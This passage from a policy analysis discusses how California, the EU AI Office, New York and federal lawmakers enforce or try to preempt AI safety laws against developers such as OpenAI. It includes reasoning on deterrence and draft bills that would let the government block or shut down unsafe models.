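Bonta filed a lawsuit about three months after announcing an investigation. By early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers about the same attack. This comparison slightly overstates California's speed, because filing a lawsuit is closer to opening proceedings than to imposing a fine, and a judgment could take years. But developers have learned that a gap in an AI law doesn't necessarily protect them from an official determined to use older laws.

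### Does credibility travel?

California's officials, laws and voters differ from the EU's, so the platform cases should hardly affect what developers expect from California. Nothing suggests that Bonta sued because the Commission had fined Apple or X. In the earlier example with resolute and weak regulators, developers saw a 50% chance that the AI enforcer shared the platform enforcer's character. For an American state, 10% seems more reasonable. At 10%, a costly platform fine raises developers' estimate of the chance that the state is resolute from 30% to only about 35%.

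Evidence can pass from one jurisdiction to another more easily than a reputation can. If documents from the California case become public, the AI Office can compare them with what OpenAI told it, and a misleading answer to the Office is punishable. Information could also go the other way. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that agree to protect it. A developer deciding how much to tell one regulator therefore has to consider what the others might find out.

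New York can build its own reputation for enforcement, and it has started to prepare. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration for developers on 10 November. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Hiring staff for a law that Congress may soon override is modest evidence that the state intends to enforce it.

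### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order meant to take control of AI regulation away from the states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws, and members of both parties have drafted bills that would do so.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Federal rules would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan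 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Later proposals were tougher on developers. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* described a bipartisan bill, introduced after the attack on Hugging Face, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. There is no sign that Congress had passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

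A federal override would not necessarily make developers safer from punishment. Under the Senate draft, they would escape state penalties of a few million dollars but could lose the right to release a model, which would cost the invented developer far more. The deterrent effect would depend heavily on who held the power to block a release. The administration that threatened tariffs over Google's fine would have to block an American company's product while Chinese competitors kept releasing theirs, and developers might reasonably doubt that it would.

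In the meantime, the uncertainty gives companies a reason to put off preparing for the state laws, just as European companies had reason to wait for the delay of the high-risk rules. It helps OpenAI less in the California case, because the House draft targets laws about AI development, while Bonta's suit relies on general laws that also apply to factories and shops. The suit might therefore continue even if Congress set SB 53 aside.
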